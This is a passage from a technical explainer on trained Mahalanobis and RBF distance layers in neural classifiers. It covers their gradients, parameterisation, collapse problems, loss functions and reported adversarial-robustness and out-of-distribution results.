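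7. Use the gradient of this loss to update A, the centres, the widths and all the network's other weights together.

Every position in a layer uses the same centres and the same matrix. For example, a grid of 14 × 14 positions with ten centres gives 196 feature vectors and 1,960 distances. Each centre represents a local pattern that proved useful in training, rather than a class as in the detectors of the previous section. Designers of older RBF networks first placed the centres with a clustering method and then fitted the output weights separately, so fitting the weights did not move the centres.

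The published formulas leave some details open. The weighted sum in step 4 yields a single number per position, but the block outputs several channels, so each channel presumably has its own weights. The softmax formula takes the combined vector directly, although this vector would normally have more entries than there are classes, so there is presumably a linear layer before the softmax.

Step 5 may explain why this network trains when some earlier deep RBF networks did not. Even if all the RBF responses are flat, a gradient can reach the earlier layers through the original features. Other deep RBF networks had been trained before, including de Alfaro's networks and LeNet-5, a 1998 digit classifier whose last layer measured Euclidean distances to a code for each class. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues overlook these when they claim on their conference poster that nobody had yet trained a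 deep RBF model successfully.

But keeping the original features also keeps the nearly linear path that is supposed to make networks vulnerable, and an attacker can work through it. The loss does not penalize the network for using that path, because it measures only how well the network classifies clean training images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues nevertheless report much higher accuracy under attack with the blocks than without them.

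On MNIST, the matrix of one layer settled within a few epochs (passes through the training data). This suggests that training was stable, but an ablation is needed to tell whether the matrix contributes to the result.

### What the gradients do

Software computes the gradients automatically, but deriving them by hand makes it clear how a trained matrix differs from an estimated one. Let d = z − c be the difference between a feature vector and a centre, and write M = LLᵀ for the matrix of the distance. If z changes by a small step δ, the squared distance becomes

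(d + δ)ᵀM(d + δ) = D + 2δᵀMd + δᵀMδ

For a small enough step, the last term is negligible, and the middle term gives the gradient with respect to the features. Moving the centre has the opposite effect.

∂D/∂z = 2Md

∂D/∂c = −2Md

For the matrix, change L by a small matrix E. The distance ‖Lᵀd‖² becomes ‖Lᵀd + Eᵀd‖², which is D + 2(Eᵀd)ᵀ(Lᵀd) plus a negligible term. Therefore

∂D/∂L = 2ddᵀL

where ddᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is d_i d_j. The response φ = exp(−βD) has the derivatives −βφ with respect to D and −φD with respect to β. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to φ, the chain rule gives

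∂loss/∂z = −2gβφ Md

∂loss/∂c = 2gβφ Md

∂loss/∂L = −2gβφ ddᵀL

∂loss/∂β = −gφD

If a larger response would reduce the loss, g is negative, and gradient descent increases the response in four ways at once. It moves the features towards the centre, moves the centre towards the features, reduces the weight M gives to the direction between them, and lowers β so that the response falls more slowly with distance. To move the features, the gradient passes back through the earlier layers and changes how the network computes them.

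The gradient for L also shows how a trained matrix differs from a covariance matrix. Since all positions and centres in a layer share the matrix, their contributions add up to −2SL, where S is the sum of gβφ ddᵀ over all of them. A covariance matrix is also a sum of terms ddᵀ, but it weights every difference equally. In S, the weight of each difference depends on how much the loss would change, and it can be positive or negative. Two directions with the same variance can therefore end up with very different weights in M if a difference along only one of them helps to tell the classes apart.

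All four gradients contain the factor φ, so the problem of flatness returns. In the two-feature example from the first section, the points (2, 1) and (2, −1) had squared Mahalanobis distances of 1.11 and 10 from the centre. The gradient of D is nine times as long at the second point (11.2 against 1.24). With β = 0.5, however, the responses are 0.574 and 0.0067, and the gradient of the response is more than nine times as long at the first point (0.356 against 0.038). The second point, which is farther from the centre in the metric, therefore has almost no influence on training.

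One way around this is to leave out the exponential. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) applies the loss directly to the distances and chooses the class with the smallest one. The gradient 2Md grows with distance, so a feature vector far from its correct centre gets a strong pull towards it. The paper also removes the saturating activation functions that LeNet-5 used in its other layers, which flatten out for large inputs and required several tricks to train.

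The expansion of D also weakens the argument from linearity, because its middle term, 2δᵀMd, is linear in the perturbation. Small changes to many features therefore add up in a quadratic distance as they do in a linear unit, and only the exponential limits their effect on the response. De Alfaro avoided this accumulation by replacing the sum over features with the largest single weighted difference, so the output at any given point depends on only one input. His distance gives each input its own trained scale, but it is not a quadratic form and cannot account for correlations between inputs.

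### Ways to parameterise the matrix

The block's distance formula contains the inverse of Ψ, which causes two difficulties. The first is the size of Ψ. The conference paper by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues gives it as K by P, where K is the number of features and P the number of output channels. But only a square matrix has an inverse, and the formula needs one row and one column per feature. Their poster gives the size as K by K, which fits. K by P may have been the intended size of A, since AAᵀ is square whatever the shape of A. But if P is smaller than K, AAᵀ is singular and has no inverse.

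The second difficulty remains when A is square, because AAᵀ is always positive semi-definite but may be singular. If every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix A is 1, for example, every entry of AAᵀ is 2, so its determinant is zero. Random starting values almost never make AAᵀ exactly singular, but training can make it nearly so. A standard safeguard is to add a small multiple of the identity, ηI, to AAᵀ before inverting. This also limits the weight of any direction to 1/η. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not say how they compute the inverse or what values A starts from.

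Training L directly in M = LLᵀ avoids the inverse. This form can represent every matrix that the inverse form can, because for any invertible A, (AAᵀ)⁻¹ equals LLᵀ when L is the transposed inverse of A. The gradients are also better behaved. With a single feature and a difference of 1 from the centre, the squared distance is D = 1/a² in the inverse form and D = l² in the direct form. Both a = 0.1 and l = 10 give D = 100, but the derivative is −2,000 with respect to a and 20 with respect to l. A gradient step on D with a learning rate of 0.001 would move a from 0.1 to 2.1, reducing D to 0.23, but would move l only to 9.98, reducing D to 99.6. Optimisers such as Adam, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used on MNIST, lessen this problem by rescaling the steps, but they do not remove the rounding errors from inverting a nearly singular matrix.

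Habib Zadeh and colleagues use the direct form, with a trained vector b in place of an explicit centre. In the notation used here, they compute ‖Lᵀz + b‖² and train both L and b. This equals the learned quadratic distance to a centre c whenever b = −Lᵀc. Each class has its own L, so different classes can have ellipsoids of different shapes, which a tied covariance does not allow.

The main drawback of a full matrix is its size, which grows with the square of the number of features. The table compares the options for 512 features.

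| Form of M | Numbers to train | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 512 | Ignores correlations |
| LLᵀ, with L of size 512 × 32 | 16,384 | Gives zero weight to at least 480 directions |
| LLᵀ, with L lower triangular | 131,328 | Large |
| LLᵀ, with L full | 262,144 | Larger, with many L for the same M |
| A full L for each of 100 classes | 26,214,400 | Needs a lot of data |

When all classes share one matrix, the linear map from the first section keeps the computation small. Applying Lᵀ to a vector of 512 features takes 262,144 multiplications per position, and computing the distance to each centre then takes only 512 more. With a separate matrix per class, the 262,144 multiplications are needed for every class.

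The triangular form is called the Cholesky factorisation. If L has positive diagonal entries, M is always invertible and corresponds to exactly one such L. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) tested standard, diagonal and Cholesky versions of a Mahalanobis layer alongside many other distances. None of the three differed significantly from the baseline after correction for the number of comparisons, so there is little evidence yet for preferring one on accuracy.

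The other forms contain redundancies. The response depends on β and M only through their product, so doubling M and halving every β changes nothing. When all centres share one matrix, only the overall scale is redundant, because the ratios between their widths still matter. When each centre has its own matrix, β is unnecessary. Rotating the columns of L also leaves M unchanged. These redundancies do not affect predictions, but they make the trained values hard to interpret. A large entry in M may only mean that β is small, so matrices from two training runs need a common scale before they can be compared. Training the logarithm of β is also sensible because it keeps β positive, and a negative β would make the response grow with distance.

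### Why not recompute the covariance for each batch?

A seemingly simpler method is to estimate a new covariance from each small training batch and use its inverse as the matrix. This keeps the matrix up to date and adds no parameters, but it can remove the training signal entirely. Huang (2026) demonstrates this problem in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* and calls it the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap".

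Take a batch of N feature vectors z_i with K features each, and subtract their mean. The batch covariance C is the average of z_i z_iᵀ. A squared distance is a single number, so it equals its own trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and the trace of a product stays the same when its factors rotate in order. Therefore

average of z_iᵀC⁻¹z_i = average of tr(C⁻¹z_i z_iᵀ) = tr(C⁻¹C) = K

The average squared distance always equals the number of features. With one feature and the values −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 2/3 and the squared distances are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which average 1. With the values −5, 1 and 4, the variance is 14 and the average is again 1. Using this average as a loss gives a gradient of zero, because no change to the features can alter the average.

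Treating C as a constant when computing the gradient does not solve the problem. The gradient is then nonzero, and each step pulls the features towards their mean. But the next covariance is smaller by the same proportion, so the average returns to K. The features keep shrinking while the loss stays the same.

The same cancellation occurs with several clusters. Huang proves it for mixtures in which each cluster has its own centre and covariance, and it also holds for a tied covariance around class centres. A loss that only pulls examples towards their own class centre therefore gets no signal from such distances. However, the result fixes only the average distance from examples to their own centres. Distances to the other classes' centres can still change, so a cross-entropy loss that compares classes keeps some signal even with a batch covariance.

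Small batches can also leave C without an inverse. With 128 images, one vector of 512 features per image and a single mean, C has variance in at most 127 directions. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, ignores the directions with no variance. If the vectors are in general position, every image then has a squared distance of exactly 127 from the mean, whatever its features are, so the distances can't even be used to identify unusual images. Convolutional feature maps are less affected because each image supplies many vectors.

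Giving the matrix its own parameters avoids the cancellation. Gradient descent changes the matrix gradually over many batches, so it does not equal the current batch's covariance, and so moving the features changes their average distance. A moving average of past covariances lies between the two approaches, and Huang uses one in part of his image experiments.

Trivial solutions are still possible with a separate matrix. Huang's loss contains a second term, the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance, which falls as the covariance shrinks. A network that maps every input to the same point can therefore reduce the loss without limit by shrinking the learned covariance towards zero. Similarly, setting M to zero in a learned quadratic distance makes every distance zero. This would minimise a loss that only penalises distance, but not the cross-entropy loss of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues,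 because every RBF response would then be 1 for every image and could not help to classify any of them.

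## What should the training loss ask of the distances?

A loss that penalises only the distance to the correct centre allows collapse, where the loss reaches its minimum but the model cannot tell the classes apart. This can happen if the matrix shrinks to zero, or if the network maps every input to a single point and places all the centres at that point.

Fixing the class centres is one way to avoid collapse. According to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, the designers of LeNet-5 first gave each class a fixed centre, a small bitmap of the character coded as +1s and −1s. No single point can coincide with ten different centres, so the network had to separate the classes. When they later trained the centres as well, they needed a second term in the loss.

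### Losses that make the classes compete

Write D_k for the distance from an input's features to class k, and D_y for the distance to the correct class. The LeNet-5 loss for one input is

D_y + log(e^(−λ) + sum over all classes k of e^(−D_k))

The second term is large when any distance is small, so it penalises closeness to the wrong classes. The constant λ works like an extra class at distance λ from every input, meant for images that show no character. Once a wrong class is well beyond λ, pushing it further away barely lowers the loss.

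Let p_k be e^(−D_k) divided by the whole expression inside the logarithm. The derivative of the loss is 1 − p_y with respect to D_y, the distance to the correct class, and −p_k with respect to the distance D_k to each wrong class. Training therefore almost stops once D_y is a few units smaller than λ and every other distance, even if the features are still some way from their centre. A network that separates the classes can bring the average loss close to zero. With ten equally common classes, a network that maps everything to one point cannot get it below log 10, or about 2.30.

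Habib Zadeh and colleagues replace the second term with a hinge, a penalty common in metric learning that is zero beyond a margin:

D_y + sum over wrong classes j of max(0, λ − D_j)

The pull towards the correct centre now stays equally strong, however small D_y is compared with the other distances. Every wrong class inside the margin λ is pushed away with the same strength, whereas the LeNet-5 loss mainly pushes away the nearest one. With ten equally common classes, a collapsed network minimises its loss by keeping every distance at λ, which gives a loss of λ per image.

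In theory, the size of λ does not affect which class is nearest. If λ doubles and the matrices and centres are rescaled so that all squared distances double too, the loss doubles and the predictions stay the same. Habib Zadeh and colleagues mostly set λ to 550 and found that accuracy on MNIST hardly changed over a wide range of values.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues also give a soft version of the loss, which replaces max(0, λ − D_j) with log(1 + e^(λ − D_j)). The two penalties are nearly equal when D_j is several units away from λ, but the soft one has no kink at D_j = λ, where it is 0.69 instead of zero. The soft loss equals the negative logarithm of a score for the correct class. They call these scores probabilities, although the scores do not add up to one.

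### A three-class example

This example has two features, three classes and λ = 10. Class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0), and both use the identity matrix. Class C's matrix gives weight only to the second feature, so its distance is the squared difference between that feature and 4. The table shows the losses for two training images of class A, and for a network whose matrices have all shrunk to zero.

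| Features | D_A | D_B | D_C | D_A alone | LeNet-5 loss | Hinge loss | Soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.002 | 3 | 4.01 |
| (3, 1) | 10 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 8.00 | 19 | 19.31 |
| Any, with zero matrices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 20 | 20.00 |

If D_A alone is the loss, the network with zero matrices achieves the lowest possible loss. The other three losses are lower for the first image's distances than for that network's distances.

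The three losses differ in whether they keep moving the first image. The LeNet-5 loss is almost zero, so training leaves the image at a distance of 2 from its centre. The hinge loss still pulls the image towards A, and pushes it away from C because 9 is less than 10. For the second image, which is nearest to B, all three losses push strongly in the right direction.

### Refusing to classify distant inputs

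A softmax classifier tends to be most confident far from its decision boundaries, even where there was no training data. A network that computes distances can instead reject an input whose smallest distance exceeds a threshold T. With the LeNet-5 loss, T = λ is the natural choice, because beyond that distance the extra class is nearer than any real one. For the soft loss, Habib Zadeh and colleagues derive a formula for T that is close to λ/2 when λ is large and gives 5.00 when λ = 10.

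In the example, a threshold of 5 rejects an input at (−2, −2), whose nearest centre is A at a distance of 8. It accepts (1, 1) as A, but it also accepts (3, 1) as B, although that input belongs to A. Both accepted inputs are at a distance of 2 from their nearest centre, so no single threshold can reject one and keep the other. Rejection therefore helps against attacks that move the features into an empty region, but not against attacks that move them close to a wrong centre.

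A lower threshold makes such an attack harder. With T = 5, the image at (1, 1) enters the region accepted as B after moving a Euclidean distance of 1.00 in feature space. With T = 3, it has to move 1.43, because there is now a gap between the regions accepted as A and B. But the lower threshold also rejects clean images of class A that lie more than 1.73 from their centre, instead of 2.24. Habib Zadeh and colleagues chose their thresholds based on the resulting loss in clean accuracy, letting it fall from about 99% to either 98% or 95% on MNIST.

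Class C has a more serious problem because its matrix has rank one, meaning that it gives weight to only one direction. The accepted region is therefore an infinite strip. An input at (20, 4) is far from all the training data, yet its distance to C is zero and the network accepts it.

The same thing happens in the deep-RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues. The matrix of class k is L_k L_kᵀ, where L_k has ten rows, one per feature, and one, two or five columns, so the distance stays the same along at least nine, eight or five directions respectively. This allows features that are irrelevant to a class to have no effect on its distance. But they justify rejection by saying that it makes the region of each class finite, and with a low-rank matrix the region extends infinitely along those directions. This matters only if some image can produce features far along them.

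Their plots of a network with one column per class also suggest that the distances behaved partly like ordinary linear scores. For each digit, the values of L_kᵀz clustered around zero for images of that digit and lay mostly on one side of zero for images of other digits, so a linear unit with a threshold could also have separated the two groups.

If examples that belong to no class are available, training can push each one away from every class centre by using the sum over all classes of max(0, λ − D_k) as its loss. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also allow a version of the distance that sums absolute values instead of squares. This version was slightly more accurate, and they used it in their attack experiments, so those results do not strictly concern a quadratic distance.

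### Gaussian likelihood and the log-determinant

A different approach treats the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution whose centre and covariance are trained. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, build their loss from the quantity

q_k = D_k/2 + ½ log det Σ_k

where Σ_k is the covariance of class k, D_k is the squared distance with the inverse of Σ_k as its matrix, and det is the determinant. Apart from a constant, q_k is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density. For equally common classes, their loss without a margin is

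q_y + log(sum over all classes k of e^(−q_k)) + w q_y

The first two terms are the cross-entropy, and resemble the LeNet-5 loss without its extra class. The last term, with a weight w of 0.1, lowers the loss when features are likely under the Gaussian of their own class. Wan and colleagues add it because cross-entropy can be low even when features are far from their centre, as long as the other centres are further away. Like the first term of the hinge loss, it keeps pulling features towards their centre after they are classified correctly.

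They also include a relative margin instead of an absolute one. They multiply the correct distance by 1 + α in the cross-entropy, so with equal covariances each wrong distance has to be more than 1 + α times the correct one. They use an α of 1 for MNIST but only 0.01 for ImageNet, reasoning that a large margin is harder to achieve with many classes.

The log-determinant prevents the matrix from shrinking to zero. For one feature with variance v and average squared difference r from the centre, the average of q_y is r/(2v) + ½ log v. If r = 1, this average is 0.5 at v = 1 but 2.31 at v = 100, so a very large covariance raises it even though all distances become small. For a fixed r, the average is lowest at v = r.

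But the network can also change r. As with Huang's loss, it can shrink the features and the covariance together without limit. The log-determinant rewards this form of collapse, although it blocks another, because q_y falls to −1.80 when r and v are 0.01 and to −4.11 when they are 0.0001.

Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) show one possible consequence in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*. They trained a small network on artificial data from three Gaussian classes, maximising the joint likelihood of the features and labels, with trained centres and one covariance shared by all classes. Two of the classes merged, the determinant of the covariance shrank to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and test accuracy was 66.6%, as expected if two of three equally common classes are indistinguishable. Accuracy was also 66.6% when they re-estimated the centres and covariance from each batch, with a moving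 average.

A short calculation explains why the loss tolerates this. The joint likelihood splits into two parts:

−log p(z, y) = −log p(y | z) − log p(z)

The first part of the loss is the classification loss, and the second rewards dense features. Merging two of three equally common classes adds about 0.46 to the average classification loss, while shrinking the determinant from 1 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the second part by about 11. Separate classes could be just as dense, but separating them lowers the loss much less than squeezing the features, so training does little to separate them while the features can still be squeezed.

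Wan and colleagues' loss is less exposed, because its classification part has eleven times the weight of its density part (1.1 against 0.1). A follow-up, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), measures the density under the whole mixture of classes instead of the correct class alone. By the same algebra, this only changes the classification weight from 1.1 to 1 if w stays the same. Both losses still have no lower limit.

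In practice, Wan and colleagues trained diagonal covariance matrices, because full ones might become singular. A 110-layer ResNet trained with their loss had an error of 4.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.32% for the center loss, which adds the squared Euclidean distance from the correct centre to a softmax loss. They took the 6.43% they list for softmax alone from the original ResNet paper instead of training that model themselves.

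The loss did little to keep predictions correct under attack. On MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, a one-step attack caused an error rate of 81.6%, compared with 84.9% for softmax. Detecting attacks worked much better. At the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, both rates were 3.1%, compared with 37.7% for softmax. An attack also designed to move the features close to a wrong centre raised the rates only to 4.3%, but it took a single step, so it is a weak test. The detector also replaced the trained covariances with the identity, so the result is not evidence in favour of a trained matrix.

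### Keeping unfamiliar inputs away from the centres

All these losses concern the training classes. They leave open where the network puts inputs of other kinds, which may land exactly on a class centre. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse and try to prevent it. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), trains a matrix W_k for each class and computes

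D_k = ‖W_k z − e_k‖² / (2nσ²)

where e_k is the class centre, n is its number of entries and σ is a fixed length scale. The response e^(−D_k) is that of an RBF unit. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the cross-entropies. Written in terms of the distances, it is

D_y − sum over wrong classes j of log(1 − e^(−D_j))

The logarithm cancels the exponential in the first term, so the pull towards the correct centre does not fade with distance as it does in many RBF networks. The second term becomes infinite when the distance to a wrong centre reaches zero, which rules out a zero matrix. For the two images in the three-class example, the losses would be 2.00 and 10.15.

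Gradient descent trains the matrices, but each centre is a slowly moving average of the transformed features W_k z of its class. The loss pushes the centres outwards with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large network weights.

To keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, they add a penalty on the gradient of the summed responses with respect to the pixels:

γ (‖gradient‖² − 1)²

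where γ sets its weight. The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages a gradient that is too small as well as one that is too large. The reason is that a classification loss lets a network ignore anything that does not bear on the label. If the label depends only on the first of two features, the best classifier ignores the second even when its value is a thousand standard deviations from normal.

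The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 at telling CIFAR-10 images, the normal data, from unfamiliar images of house numbers. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so training with distances improved detection only when the penalty was included. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and an epoch of training took 103 seconds instead of 27. The penalty made little difference on a pair of simpler datasets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation is speculative, because the penalty does not constrain directions perpendicular to the gradient, so a network could still ignore changes along them.

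*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on larger tasks, namely CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a ResNet-50. It attributes this to the gradient penalty and reports better results with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. DUQ is still available in the library *probly* (2026), but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites evidence that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

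The lower side of the penalty also works against adversarial robustness. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that earlier researchers pushed the gradient towards zero to resist attacks, whereas DUQ keeps it from becoming small. A network that is sensitive to every change in its input may detect unfamiliar images well and still let an attacker easily push an image across a class boundary.

A more recent loss has almost the same form but estimates its matrix. Wang, Lyu and Banerjee (2025), in *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast*, fine-tune language models to pick out one kind of text, such as sarcasm, from everything else. They measure D from the mean of the target class, using the covariance of that class's features. For a target text x and another text u, with n features, the loss is

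D(x)/n − log(1 − e^(−D(u)/n))

Recomputing the mean and covariance from the same texts at each step makes the first term always average 1, by the trace argument from the previous section. Only the second term, which pushes other texts away, would then train the network.

That may be enough for the task. After one epoch, the method matched or beat most results of four language models fine-tuned for up to five epochs on sarcasm, metaphor and sexism. To decide whether a new text belongs to the class, Wang, Lyu and Banerjee compare its distance with a cut-off from the Beta distribution, which the scaled distances would follow if the features were Gaussian. They still calibrate the cut-off on held-out data. Their experiments measure ordinary classification and include no gradient-based attacks.

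### Putting attacked inputs into the loss

A loss computed only on clean images does not measure how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested networks trained to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. They classified each test image by its nearest reference image. On three datasets, accuracy was at least 59.1% on clean images but at most 4.0% under PGD, so having well-separated classes in feature space did not make these networks robust.

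The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the training images at each step and trains the network on the results. A loss on distances between images complicates this, because the loss for one image depends on the others in the batch. Panum and colleagues reduce the computation by perturbing only one image in each pair or triple. They also propose penalizing the largest feature-space distance between an image and any permitted perturbation of it. With adversarial training, accuracy on a dataset of product photographs was 53.6% under an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.01.

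Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, combine adversarial training with an ordinary softmax classifier. They observed that attacks move an image's features away from its true class and into the cluster of a false one. To counter this, they add a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time:

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

Here a is the feature vector of an attacked image, p that of a clean image from the same class, and n that of a clean image from another class. The loss is zero when a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin α. If all the features pointed in the same direction, the loss would be α for every triple, so collapsing the features does not eliminate the loss. For n, Mao and colleagues choose the closest image of another class in a small batch, because most random images are already so far away that they give no training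 signal.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 20 steps, 20 random restarts and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Adversarial logit pairing, the stronger baseline, also penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 45.98% |
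| Triplet loss, random image as n | 81.02% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, closest image as n | 86.21% | 50.03% |

The gain over the better baseline is about four percentage points, and it disappears when n is chosen at random. Under the same kind of attack, the gain was 1.86 points on MNIST and less than one point on Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues also tried several other attacks, but their work predates AutoAttack, so the absolute figures may be somewhat too high.

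The distance D in this loss is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It has no trained parameters, and the network still classifies with a softmax layer rather than with D. All of the improvement therefore comes from changes to the network, mainly in how it computes features for attacked images. Mao and colleagues did not test whether replacing the fixed angular distance with a trained matrix would increase the improvement.

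## Is it better to fix the geometry and train the features to fit it?

The distances described so far are fitted to the features, either by estimating a covariance or by training a matrix. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) instead fix the class centres and covariance before training, then train only the network to produce features that match them.

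Fixing the geometry and training the features to fit it removes several problems, if it works. There is no matrix to estimate or invert, and a tied covariance should fit because the network learns features that suit it. Fixed class centres cannot merge, and the distance between them is known before training starts.

### Where to put the centres

Pang, Du and Zhu start from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for data from Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. When the classes are equally common, it picks the class whose centre is nearest in Mahalanobis distance. They set the shared covariance to the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance becomes the Euclidean distance.

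Let Δ be the distance between two centres. The boundary between their classes lies halfway, and the average distance of a random member of either class from this boundary is

√(2/π) e^(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2)(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This average grows with Δ and soon becomes almost equal to Δ/2. (It also counts the distances of points already on the wrong side, which matters only if the classes overlap a lot.) Pang, Du and Zhu define a classifier's robustness as the smallest such average over all pairs of classes, and approximate it by half the smallest distance between two centres.

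Without a limit, one could increase this measure forever by moving the centres outwards. They therefore allow no centre to be further than r from the origin, and prove that with m classes

half the smallest distance ≤ r √(m / (2(m − 1)))

The bound follows because the squared distances between all pairs of centres add up to at most m²r². There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2mr²/(m − 1), and the smallest cannot exceed the average. The bound is reached only if all centres have length r and are equally far apart. They then form a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four), which requires a feature space of at least m − 1 dimensions.

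For three classes in two dimensions with r = 2, the centres can be (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). Each pair is 3.46 apart, so every centre is 1.73 from the nearest boundary, which equals the bound. If we move the centres to (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), they are still on the same circle, but the smallest distance between centres is 2.83 and the margin falls to 1.41.

### What the optimality result assumes

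The result holds only if the features follow the chosen distribution. In the triangle, about 7% of class A's members fall outside its region when both features have a standard deviation of 1. The share rises to about 31% if the second feature has a standard deviation of 3. A distance estimated from the data would give the second feature less weight, but a fixed distance can't adjust, so the network has to remove the extra variation.

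The theorem also concerns robustness in feature space, whereas an attacker changes pixels. Multiplying all features and centres by ten makes every margin ten times as large, but the same altered images still fool the classifier. Pang, Du and Zhu state that robustness in feature space leads to robustness in the input space, but they do not prove it.

They chose the scale r = 10 by cross-validation. With ten classes, this puts the centres 14.9 apart, which gives a margin of 7.45 standard deviations if the features have the assumed spread.

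### From fixed centres to a centre loss

Pang, Du and Zhu train the network with a cross-entropy loss on the distances to the fixed centres. Because the centres all have the same length, most terms cancel, and the loss becomes that of an ordinary softmax layer with frozen weights. This loss separates the classes without making their features Gaussian. It keeps the classification part of the likelihood split in the previous section and drops the feature-density part.

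Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, a later paper from the same group, identify this as a weakness. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss keeps the simplex but drops the softmax during training. For an image of class y with fixed centre μ_y, it is

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

The table compares the two losses for an image of class A in the triangle.

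| Features | Cross-entropy with fixed centres | Centre loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), equally far from all centres | 1.10 | 2 |
| (2, 0), the centre of A | 0.005 | 0 |
| (20, 0), far beyond the centre | below 10⁻²⁵ | 162 |

Cross-entropy pushes features away from the centre because it is lowest for those furthest out, while the centre loss pulls them back. Fixed centres also rule out collapse here, as they did in LeNet-5, because a network that maps every image to one point has a high loss. If the classes are equally common, its average loss is at least r²/2, or 50 when r = 10.

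Training the covariances does not stop the outward drift either. With a single feature z and two classes whose distances are D_A = 2z² and D_B = (z − 4)², cross-entropy for an image of class A is lowest at z = −4, although A's centre is at 0. For an image of class B, it keeps falling as z increases past B's centre at 4. Pang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for matrices that are multiples of the identity, using an approximation that includes only the nearest wrong class. They apply the argument to the loss of Wan and colleagues, but they leave out its extra term, which pulls features towards their own class centre.

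They expect compact features to help because robust classifiers seem to need more training data than ordinary ones. If the features of a class cluster around its centre, each feature vector has many training examples nearby. This is an unproven intuition, and it concerns only clean images.

### The robustness that the group reported

The first results looked impressive. In 2018, a ResNet-32 with fixed centres had an error of 8.04% on clean CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than a softmax network's 7.13%. Under the iterative attack BIM with an L-infinity limit of 0.04, the fixed-centre network classified 91.2% of images correctly, compared with 5.5% for softmax. At a limit of 0.20, which lets each pixel value change by up to 51 on a 0–255 scale, it still classified 89.7% correctly.

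Another result in the same paper should have raised doubts. The CW attack fooled the network on nearly every image, with an average distortion of 2.80 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. This was about four times the 0.67 it needed for the softmax network, but still small, which suggests that BIM failed to find errors that existed.

The 2019 paper retested the older method alongside the new loss. For networks trained with the new loss, the attacks directly targeted the distances to the centres. The table gives the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. "Center loss" means the older loss from the previous section, whose centres move during training.

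| Training method | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| Center loss | 92.8% | at most 1% | 4.3% |
| Fixed centres with cross-entropy (2018) | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| Wan and colleagues' Gaussian loss | 92.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| Centre loss with random fixed centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
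| Adversarial training with softmax | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training with Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

The 2018 method lost almost all its apparent robustness, even though the perturbation limit was smaller than before. Under untargeted attack, the new loss kept about 70% of its reported gain over softmax when its centres were random, so the optimal arrangement accounted for the smaller part of the gain. With adversarial training, the gain was only 1.1 points.

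A later independent evaluation, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), found that the centre loss alone gave no robust accuracy at this limit, and that combining it with adversarial training gave much less robustness than reported.

### Matching a whole distribution

The centre loss is lowest when every feature vector lies exactly on its centre, which would make the variance within each class zero. The original assumption was that the features of each class have variance 1 in every direction. *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to match the spread as well as the centre.

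The network has one feature per class. The target for each class is a Gaussian with mean 70 in its own feature, mean 0 in the others, and variance 1 in every direction. These centres also form a regular simplex. Any two are 99 apart, so each is 49.5 standard deviations from the nearest boundary.

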